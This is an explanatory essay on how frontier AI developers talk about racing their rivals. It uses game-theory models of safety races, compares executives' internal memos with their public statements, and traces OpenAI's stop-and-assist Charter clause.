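# How AI developers talk about competing with rivals, and how their public-good missions fit with competitive strategy

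## What counts as admitting to a race, and why does it matter for safety?

A handful of companies, called frontier developers, build artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021. Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models inside Google, Meta runs its own laboratory, and Elon Musk started xAI in 2023. Several Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also compete.

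Most of these companies state a public purpose, or mission, alongside their commercial one. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use similar language. All of these companies also compete for customers, researchers, capital and technical leadership.

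A developer's mission and its commercial interests are often compatible, since revenue pays for safety research and customers dislike models that misbehave. They conflict when caution delays a release. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and its safety staff want to test it until June. The public gets most of the benefit of those three months, while the company alone loses three months of its lead. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls this a hazard externality, because each laboratory gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, had argued that competition could turn responsible development into a collective action problem, where everyone would gain if all took care but each has a reason not to.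 The bad outcome is a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts precautions because it expects the others to.

### Rivalry, dependence and influence

Developers that talk about competition may be admitting to quite different things. The categories below are only a reading aid, not an established scale.

A developer may admit to *rivalry*, meaning that other companies make similar products and could take its customers. Any firm can say this, and a reader learns almost nothing about safety from it.

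A developer may admit to *dependence*, meaning that what rivals do changes how long it tests, which safeguards it applies or how fast it trains the next model. In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and take it to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down only if its rivals did. Some developers also admit to dependence in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. These frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets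 precautions vary with what rivals do.

A developer may also admit to *influence*, meaning that its own launches, spending or announcements make its rivals go faster. Influence need not be harmful. Anthropic uses the phrase "race to the top" for the hope that good safety practice will spread this way. Influence is hard to prove from outside, but the company that reacted sometimes supplies the evidence. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's own report that it launched a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The episode shows how quickly a laboratory can respond to news of a rival's progress, but the contest was over a mathematical result and is not evidence that anyone cut safety tests.

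A company can admit that it competes with rivals but deny that its conduct depends on theirs, for instance by promising to take fixed precautions whatever they do. Dependence and influence are harder to separate across a whole industry. If every developer's pace depends on the others, then every developer also influences the others' pace. If they all say they are responding to rivals and none admits to influencing them, their accounts are inconsistent.

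### Careful or rushed: two versions of the problem

Dependence matters for safety because it can trap developers into rushing even when they would all prefer to be careful. How firmly it traps them depends on what they stand to gain. Suppose two developers must each choose to be careful or to rush without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are one developer's payoffs, with higher being better. Only their order and rough spacing matter.

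| Own choice | Rival's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3 | 4 |
| Careful | Rush | 1 | 1 |
| Rush | Careful | 4 | 3 |
| Rush | Rush | 2 | 2 |

The two games differ only in which outcome is worth 4 and which is worth 3. In the prisoner's dilemma the best result is to rush while the rival is careful. In the assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma, the best result is for both to be careful.

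In a prisoner's dilemma between two AI developers, each does better by rushing, whatever the other does. If its rival is careful, a developer scores 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If its rival rushes, it scores 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. So both rush and score 2, although both would have scored 3 if they had been careful. Trust does not help, because a developer that is completely sure of its rival's good faith still does better by rushing.

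"We will if they will" therefore needs either enforcement or repetition to hold. A penalty of more than 1 point for rushing lowers its payoff from 4 to below 3 when the other developer is careful, and from 2 to below 1 when the other rushes, so care becomes the better choice in both cases. Repetition can work without a penalty. Suppose the two developers face the same choice round after round, and each stays careful until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. A developer that rushes first gains 1 point once (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 point in each round after that (2 instead of 3). Restraint holds if each round counts for at least half as much as the one before it. That condition fails for a developer that thinks the first company to reach AGI wins for good, because there would be no later round in which it could be punished.

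In the assurance game, a developer with a careful rival scores 4 for being careful and 3 for rushing, so a developer that trusts its rival to be careful has no reason to rush. If the rival rushes, the developer scores 1 for being careful and 2 for rushing. The outcome is stable if both are careful or if both rush, but both score lower if they rush.

If the rival will be careful with probability *p*, care is worth 1 + 3*p* on average and rushing is worth 2 + *p*, so care is the better choice when *p* is above one half. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) stresses that the required confidence in the rival is always less than certainty and drops as the gap between the good and bad outcomes widens. In its illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and the other side gets nothing. Restraint is then the better choice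 when the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in nine. The paper is about states racing to superintelligence, where survival is at stake. Companies that mostly fear losing market share may not see so wide a gap.

Axios calls the developers' situation a prisoner's dilemma in the headline of a July 2026 news report, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) attributes the same picture to those who want nations to race, and rejects it, partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, which game the developers are playing depends on how dangerous the technology is. When the risk is low relative to the profit from continuing, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if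 its rival stops. Two executives with the same commercial interests could therefore sincerely disagree about which game they are playing because they disagree about the danger.

The Davos answers sound like an assurance game, but words alone cannot establish that. A developer that plans to rush also wants its rival to be careful, because its payoff is then 4 rather than 2 in one game and 3 rather than 2 in the other. It therefore has reason to say "we will if they will" too. This is why outsiders look for costly signals, which are statements or acts that would disadvantage an insincere party.

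### "Racing to the precipice"

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known formal treatment of the problem and predates OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It models *n* teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

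Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of watching another team win is worth *s* × *e*. But the reduction also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. Teams therefore settle at *s* = μ/(*en*), where the expected gain equals the expected loss, or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to be the one whose shortcut matters. This is much the same effect as Gan's externality.

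Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information. The table applies their formulas to one case, with maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and a capability range twice as wide as the safety range (μ = 2).

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, 2 teams | Disaster risk, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of teams' capabilities increases the risk here, which surprised the authors. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. Teams without this knowledge cannot adjust their risks in this way. Halving the enmity between teams reduces the risk with five ignorant teams from 60 to 20 per cent. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot,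 because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

The percentages come from a hypothetical race and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions always reduce speed, that one winner takes everything and that all teams dislike each other equally. Each team chooses only once, and teams cannot monitor each other, retaliate or sign agreements. No regulator oversees them. Armstrong and colleagues suggested extending the model to include imprecise information, different levels of enmity between teams and a race that unfolds over time.

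The result about knowledge depends on whether the contest is one-shot or continuing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If a firm can hide its internal progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. This is compatible with the earlier result because knowing a rival's strength helps a team decide how much to gamble in a one-shot contest, while in a continuing one it also lets a firm check that its rival is holding back. Frontier developers release models every few months and can react to one another, so the continuing version looks closer to their situation, at least until one of them believes the finish is near.

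Gan's more recent model is relevant to the argument that no company can slow down alone. In his calibration, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top human experts. A common rule would extend that to 69 months. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace by itself, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit. Gan took the 18 months from a worked scenario and set the strength of competition to produce that pace, so his figures are not evidence that a race exists. The model does help explain why a developer might decline to slow down alone and still want a rule that binds everyone.

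There is also a little experimental evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers in a repeated game where "safe" development moved a player 1 step and "unsafe" development moved them 1.5 steps but carried a growing chance of a setback. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that a higher maximum risk would make players safer. Players chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had, and those who had fallen behind tended to choose it more than those ahead. These were exploratory findings from 338 people in a stylised game, who did not have to answer to a board, but the pattern matches what developers describe when they admit that their own choices depend on what rivals do.

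### Disclosure, excuse and provocation

Any of these companies might say, "We cannot slow down alone, because our rivals would overtake us." This may be an honest disclosure. In an assurance game with too little trust, the statement is true, and it helps legislators see that a rule binding every company could slow them all down when appeals to conscience cannot.

Admitting to a race may also be an excuse. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would rush even if its rivals were careful, so blaming them misstates its reasons. It also matters whether the speaker supports measures that would relieve the pressure. Someone who cites the race as a reason to reject common rules is not really asking for help in escaping it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional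 hearings, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen using it in an essay against AI safety regulation.

Saying that there is a race may also help to bring one about. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, assessed the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. They thought the talk reflected real shifts in strategy, but they looked for ways of framing AI development that would encourage collaboration instead. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, warned that people who believe in a race may feel obliged to cut corners to win, whether or not the race is real.

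The assurance game shows how this could happen. If a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability 0.6, care is worth 2.8 and rushing 2.6. If speeches about an all-out race then lower that estimate to 0.4, care is worth 2.2 and rushing 2.4. The developer's best choice is now to rush, even though the technology and the payoffs have not changed. In a prisoner's dilemma the same speeches would do less damage, because both sides were going to rush anyway.

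Even a sincere safety warning can have this effect. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model while helping defenders patch them. Competitors also learned from the announcement what Anthropic could now build. In Ding's model, a rival that hears such a warning weighs the confirmed danger, which makes rushing riskier, against the likelihood that the sender is ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. Under some conditions the rival speeds up. Ding notes that public records are not enough to establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. He also finds that if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower chance of a shared accident, its voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk, even after counting the rival's response.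 This may no longer hold if the laboratory has outside rewards for warning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing", in effect alleging that Anthropic had such a reward.

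## How openly do developers say they are racing other companies?

Nearly every frontier developer admits that it competes with rivals, and several have admitted that their decisions depend on what rivals do. Hardly any admit that they influence their rivals. Executives tell staff to work faster because rivals are gaining, but tell outsiders that it would be better if everyone could slow down. Google and OpenAI are the best cases for comparing internal and public statements, because reporters have obtained messages that their leaders wrote for staff.

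### Google's leaders, to staff and to Davos

In February 2025 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, wrote to the people who build Gemini that "the final race to AGI is afoot". He thought Google could win but would have to "turbocharge our efforts". He recommended working about 60 hours a week and being in the office at least every weekday. Brin meant the memo for staff, but The New York Times reported it, and a day later The Verge published the full text in *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*.

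In the memo, Brin acknowledged both that Google was racing its rivals and that its pace depended on theirs, since he gave faster competition as the reason to speed up. It is less clear whether he also wanted less caution. His last point was that Google "can't keep building nanny products", because its products were "overrun with filters and punts". The Verge took this as an apparent push to remove Gemini's guardrails. But Brin did not mention tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which are different from filters that stop a chatbot from answering harmless questions. The memo is good evidence of what Brin, a powerful founder, wanted, but weaker evidence of what Google decided, because he held a board seat and no executive post. Fortune noted that his advice on office attendance did not change Google's official rule of three days a week.

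Brin wrote a similar memo in April 2026, after Google had briefly taken the lead with Gemini 3 and then lost it. He told engineers that "to win the final sprint", Google had to "urgently bridge the gap" in agentic execution, a model's ability to carry out long tasks such as programming on its own. The public knows this memo only through a report by The Information, a technology news site. TechRadar's *'We must urgently bridge the gap'* summarises that report.

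That same month Brin urged hundreds of Google DeepMind employees to move faster, according to one anonymous source quoted in Cai's (2026) Reuters report, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. Anthropic had just previewed Claude Mythos, the model whose announcement Ding used to study how safety warnings can speed rivals up. The timing fits Ding's worry, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's warning prompted Brin's push. The memo concerned Anthropic's lead in coding tools, which Google would have had reason to chase even if Anthropic had never issued a warning.

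Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until he became its chair in August 2026, has sounded quite different in public. At Davos in January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said he had always been confident that Google would get back to the top of the leaderboards, and he credited its recovery to a return of "intensity and focus" and a start-up mentality. Later he suggested that a slightly slower pace might be good for society, "but that would require some coordination". He also said that if different projects were racing each other, it would be "much harder to make sure" that their systems were technically safe.

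Hassabis, the head of a leading laboratory, told a public audience that racing makes safety harder, which Brin had not told the staff. But his "I think so" on a pause, quoted earlier, applied only if every competitor paused too. In his longer reply, which *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces in part, he said he had always dreamed that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close. He did not say what Google would do if most rivals paused and one refused, or whether Google's own releases were making the others hurry.

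Employees were blunter. In the Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), a Google DeepMind engineer said, "People are pushing themselves really hard because it is a race." The engineer described 60-hour weeks and a feeling of needing to catch up. Google replied that AI was an intensely competitive field and pointed to researchers who had said publicly that they were excited about their work, but it did not address the complaint about pace.

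Competition can delay a release as well as speed it up. Cai reports that Google delayed its new flagship Gemini model by two months in 2026 because internal tests showed it still trailed rivals in areas such as coding. A company that fears an unfavourable comparison may wait, but it uses the extra time to make the model stronger, not necessarily safer.

### OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. In a memo that month, quoted by The Daily Upside, Sam Altman warned OpenAI's staff that the model could "create some temporary economic headwinds" and that he expected "the vibes out there to be rough for a bit". On December 1 he wrote in a second memo that "we are at a critical time for ChatGPT" and declared a "code red", a company-wide order to put other work aside and improve ChatGPT.

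The public knows the code red memo only through press reports. The Information broke the story, and Goldman (2025) relayed it for Fortune in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) also cited accounts from people familiar with the memo. OpenAI's executives then discussed the alert openly, confirming that it existed, but outsiders have had to judge its tone and contents from a few quoted phrases.

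OpenAI was still ahead with consumers. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, while Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by the autumn. OpenAI's position with business customers looked weaker. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures put OpenAI's share at 27 per cent, against 40 per cent for Anthropic and 21 per cent for Gemini. OpenAI disputes those figures and points out that Menlo has invested in Anthropic. The article also reports that the alert was to last eight weeks and that OpenAI postponed advertising, an expanded shopping service and, to a lesser extent, agents.

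OpenAI's executives made a narrower admission to the press, acknowledging that the company had shifted staff and resources in response to a rival but not that this had changed a release date. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told reporters that the code red was meant to "marshal resources in one particular area" and to define what could wait. She said that GPT-5.2, the model OpenAI released that week, had been in the works for months and that its timing was not directly related to the code red, although the extra resources and focus had helped the launch. Nobody in these accounts said whether the push affected safety testing, though the postponed projects were all commercial.

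Altman gave his own account in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz later in December. He called code reds "relatively low stakes, somewhat frequent things to do" and said OpenAI had declared one over the Chinese developer DeepSeek earlier that year (Kantrowitz, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*). He compared a new competitor to a pandemic, in which acting early is worth much more than acting late. He expected to declare code reds once or twice a year for a long time, as part of "making sure that we win in our space" (Briefly, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has gone 'code red' multiple times*). He also volunteered that Google could have managed to "smash us" if it had taken OpenAI seriously in 2023 (quoted in Silicon Canals).

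Altman told staff it was "a critical time" but later called the situation "relatively low stakes" in public. He may have changed his message to suit the audience, or he may have been less worried by then, since he also told Kantrowitz that Gemini 3 had not so far had the impact OpenAI feared. He was as open about the rivalry with podcast listeners as with employees. Kahn and colleagues quote him as having said, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen."

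That sentence is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of its purpose. OpenAI says that it does not want to "see power concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals", and its 2018 Charter promises to stop competing in one circumstance. A company that denied every competitor oxygen would leave power very concentrated. Altman could answer that OpenAI has to stay ahead to spread the benefits widely, but then the mission becomes a reason to win, and outsiders need a way to tell that reason from an ordinary commercial one.

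In an April 2026 blog post, written after an attack on his home, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AGI has a "'ring of power' dynamic" that "makes people do crazy things" (quoted in PC Gamer, 2026). He blamed the ambition to be "the one to control AGI". In the quoted lines he treated this ambition as a general temptation and did not connect it with any particular decision by OpenAI.

Google and OpenAI have said little about their effect on each other, but their code reds are good evidence that each influenced the other. Google declared one after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Its effort to catch up eventually produced Gemini 3, which led OpenAI to declare its own code red in 2025. "In a different world," Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025, Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, but its version "still had a lot of issues" when OpenAI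 launched first. Goldman observes that Google's troubles continued after it entered the market, when Gemini produced ahistorical images and search summaries told people to eat glue and rocks. We would expect such failures if Google had hurried, though products can also fail without being rushed. Pichai conceded that Google lost its place by waiting, but he did not say what it did differently once it stopped waiting.

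### Companies that say they are doing something else

Microsoft has gone furthest in rejecting the language of racing. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that people can control and that mostly work within particular domains such as medicine. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote, "We reject narratives about a race to AGI."

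Later in the same essay, Suleyman described a race without calling it one. He wrote of hard trade-offs made under "immense competitive pressure", and of a collective action problem in which less safe models of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. He thought companies and governments would have to coordinate to solve it. He clearly admitted that the industry's companies depend on one another, but was less clear about Microsoft's own position. If less safe models can develop faster, a company that accepts limits will fall behind, and Suleyman did not say how far behind Microsoft was willing to fall.

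Suleyman was similarly divided in an interview that week with Albergotti (2025), published in Semafor as *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. He called himself an accelerationist who wants to go as fast as possible, but he also said that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission" and that Microsoft would have to give up some capability to keep people in control. Albergotti believed the concern about safety was genuine but saw a business reason for it too, because Microsoft sells mainly to companies, which would rather have reliable software than brilliant but unpredictable software. On that view, Microsoft gives up less by being cautious than Suleyman's talk of a tough trade-off suggests.

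Reporters doubted that Microsoft had left the race. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented the launch as a sign that the company intended to catch up, and Fortune (2025) described the word "humanist" as a deliberate contrast with rivals such as OpenAI and Meta. Refusing to race can help a company compete if customers and recruits prefer a company that refuses.

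Mark Zuckerberg took a similar line in July 2025. In Meta's public letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would put it in everyone's hands. He contrasted this with unnamed "others in the industry" who, he said, want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on "a dole of its output". He called the rest of the decade the decisive period, which would ordinarily be a reason to hurry, but he never mentioned a race.

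Zuckerberg admitted only to rivalry, which he presented as a disagreement about what AI is for. He did not mention that Meta was behind. Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you* (2025) points out that his letter came within hours of a Meta earnings call, while the company was trying to catch up with Google, OpenAI and others. That effort included recruitment, and Goldman lists Meta among the companies that had drawn away dozens of OpenAI's top researchers. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, has been franker about the company's position. He said in January 2026 that the Llama 4 model had been a "disappointment" that "wasn't amazing at anything", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

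Safe Superintelligence makes the strongest claim to be outside the race. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 solely to build a controllable superintelligence. Its founding announcement said that its business model insulated safety and progress from short-term commercial pressures, which implies that companies with products are exposed to them. The claim is partly plausible, because a company with no products can't lose customers by taking time to run another test. But Safe Superintelligence still needs investors, chips and researchers. And if its founders came to believe that a careless rival was about to build superintelligence first, they would have a non-commercial reason to rush.

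Mistral, the French developer, mostly talks about rivals as other software companies do. When it launched its Medium 3 model in May 2025, it advertised performance at or above 90 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 at a much lower price. This comparison is useful to customers, but it doesn't show how rivals affect Mistral's precautions.

### Quarrels in public

Developers also accuse one another, and these exchanges are openly hostile but reveal little about how the companies behave. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would carry advertisements, about seven weeks after the code red had delayed them. Anthropic, which has no advertisements in Claude, mocked the decision in a Super Bowl campaign. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) reports that Altman called the campaign "deceptive".

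The dispute was about how a chatbot should make money. Neither side had to discuss whether competition changed its safety work, and viewers would not have learned from it that these companies consider their technology dangerous. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had been more informative at Davos a few weeks earlier. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining question would be competition "between me and Demis", which he was "very confident that we can work out". He was acknowledging that the two companies are rivals and depend on each other, though he did not explain how they would settle the matter.

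Elon Musk is fighting OpenAI in court over its non-profit origins while his own AI company, xAI (now SpaceXAI, after merging into SpaceX), competes with it. In January 2026 he posted part of the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and wrote that OpenAI's leaders had discussed a conspiracy to "steal the charity". Brockman said the excerpts had been chosen dishonestly. OpenAI said Musk was "trying everything he can to slow down OpenAI for his personal benefit". Transformer reports the exchange.

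Musk presented the contest as a moral grievance and said nothing there about xAI's own speed or safeguards. In its reply, OpenAI treated an attempt to slow it down as an attack by a competitor. A developer can respond this way to anyone with a commercial interest who asks for restraint, even if that person is right.

### The statements side by side

The table has one dated statement for each developer, with separate rows for Google and Google DeepMind because Brin and Hassabis spoke so differently.

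| Developer | Statement | Audience | Admission | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | February 2025, Brin: "the final race to AGI is afoot" | Gemini staff; full text leaked | Rivalry and dependence | Whether faster work means shorter safety tests |
| Google DeepMind | January 2026, Hassabis: a slower pace "would require some coordination" | Davos | Rivalry and dependence | What Google would do if only some rivals slowed |
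| OpenAI | December 2025, Altman: "a critical time for ChatGPT" | Staff; press reports only | Rivalry and dependence | Any effect on safety testing |
| Anthropic | January 2026, Amodei: competition "between me and Demis" can be worked out | Davos | Rivalry and dependence | How the companies would do it |
| Microsoft | November 2025, Suleyman: "We reject narratives about a race to AGI" | Public essay | Rivalry; dependence for the industry | How far behind Microsoft would let itself fall |
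| Meta | July 2025, Zuckerberg: Meta is "distinct from others in the industry" | Public letter | Rivalry | That Meta was trying to catch up |
| SpaceXAI | January 2026, Musk: OpenAI conspired to "steal the charity" | Social media | Rivalry, by implication | xAI's own pace and safeguards |
| Mistral | May 2025: Medium 3 nearly matches Claude at a lower price | Customers | Rivalry | How rivals affect its precautions |
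| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024: insulated from short-term commercial pressures | Public announcement | Denies dependence | Pressure from investors, or from a rival close to the goal |

### Do audience and market position explain the candour?

It is partly true both that leaders speak frankly about racing to staff and guardedly to the public, and that companies talk about it most when they are behind.

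Brin's memos fit the idea that how developers talk about racing depends on their audience. He told staff to win a race, and no Google executive used such language at Davos. But the contrast could come from the speaker, since Brin and Hassabis may want different things. Altman is a better test because he addressed both audiences about the same event within three weeks. He sounded more alarmed to one than to the other but admitted nearly the same things to both. Suleyman called himself an accelerationist and rejected the race in the same week, both times in public.

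Developers seem to admit to competitive pressure for different purposes depending on their audience. In the memos, Brin and Altman present pressure from rivals as a reason for employees to work harder, and neither is quoted as regretting it. In interviews with outsiders, leaders describe the same pressure as a problem that governments, or all the companies together, should solve. An employee who read only the memos might not realise that some of the industry's leaders think the pace is too fast, while the interviews alone might leave a legislator unaware of how hard the same companies were pushing.

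Leaks are also a poor sample of what companies tell their staff. In early 2025 Meta fired about 20 employees for leaking, and Bosworth told a staff meeting, "We just fire those people", according to remarks leaked to The Verge. If one company punishes leaks more effectively than another, it will appear to talk less about racing, even if its executives discuss it just as much in private.

Market position explains somewhat better how openly companies say they are racing. Google was behind when Brin wrote each of his memos, and Altman declared the code red when OpenAI's lead was shrinking. When Hassabis said he would favour a universal pause, Gemini 3 had recently put Google in front, and a pause may suit whoever is leading. But Microsoft and Meta were both behind in 2025, and in public they disowned the race or ignored it. A company that is behind may tell its staff to catch up while telling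 the public that it is heading somewhere better. Zuckerberg's letter and Suleyman's essay fit the public part of this explanation, but outsiders would need the companies' internal memos to check what staff were told.

The most urgent language about a race to AGI in any of these statements came from Google's co-founder, Brin, although Google appears to have less financial need to win than OpenAI or Anthropic. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model is close to existential for those two companies, while Google could do well without it because it also owns chips, a cloud business and popular applications. Brin's memo suggests a reason for his urgency. He expected AGI to arrive through "takeoff", when AI improves itself, and someone who believes that may think a strong business is little protection against coming second.

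Hassabis's record also fits poorly with the cynical reading. Google had fallen behind again by July 2026, and he was still asking for restraint. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted a US-led watchdog for the most powerful models. A cynic could argue that a regulator would help Google by slowing the leaders. But if leading and trailing both count as selfish reasons to want restraint, then market position could explain any statement, so it can't show whether Hassabis meant what he said.

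## What became of OpenAI's promise to stop competing?

In April 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. OpenAI has not withdrawn this promise, called the stop-and-assist clause. It was still in the company's Charter in June 2026, eight months after OpenAI assured two state attorneys general that it would use the Charter's principles. But Sam Altman left the promise out of the new principles he published for the company in April 2026, and the Charter does not specify who would decide when to act on it.

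### A non-profit with a rival in mind

OpenAI announced itself on December 11, 2015 as a non-profit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders argued that research "free from financial obligations" could focus better on doing good. They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", so they treated safety as a limit on sharing from the start. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the statement, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website a day later.

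The founders claimed freedom from investors, but a laboratory without investors can still hurry if it fears who else might develop AI first. The founders' emails show that they had this fear before OpenAI existed. In May 2015, Altman told Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind. The message is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of correspondence released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts.

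Musk was more frightened of DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote to Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" rose every year, according to emails that OpenAI released. In another message that year he said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* also reports that he feared Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

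These emails are good evidence of motive because the writers were not addressing the public. But they are a selection, and OpenAI published some of them to win an argument with Musk. Altman's reasoning is still clear enough. He thought AI was coming anyway, so someone better than the current leader should build it, and any later founder could reason the same way about OpenAI.

Competing with Google was expensive. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year, although he thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in the end. Musk wrote in one email, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." According to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2024), Musk gave the non-profit under $45 million, and other donors together gave over $90 million.

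In OpenAI's account, its leaders and Musk agreed in late 2017 that the next step was to create a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with majority ownership and initial control of the board. The others refused because they thought no individual should have absolute control. In early February 2018 he forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". He then left, saying that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. OpenAI wrote this account in response to a lawsuit against it, but published emails that support parts of it. Competition with Google, which had helped motivate OpenAI's founding as a non-profit, had become an argument for a for-profit within about two years.

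### What the clause commits OpenAI to

OpenAI published the Charter two months after the Tesla email. In it, OpenAI uses AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work of economic value. OpenAI says it is concerned that late-stage development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it suggests that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

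The promise fits the mission, because OpenAI also says in the Charter that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others build beneficial AGI. The promise targets the last round of the repeated game described earlier, where the incentives to race are worst. A leader that expects help from its closest pursuer has less reason to hurry through that round. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the promise would amount to removing the enmity between two teams, and teams without enmity take full precautions.

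The Charter doesn't define "value-aligned" or say how to decide which projects qualify. By default, OpenAI's leaders would decide, and they would have to vouch for a competitor when they had the most to lose by doing so. An outside judge or a published test would have reduced that conflict of interest.

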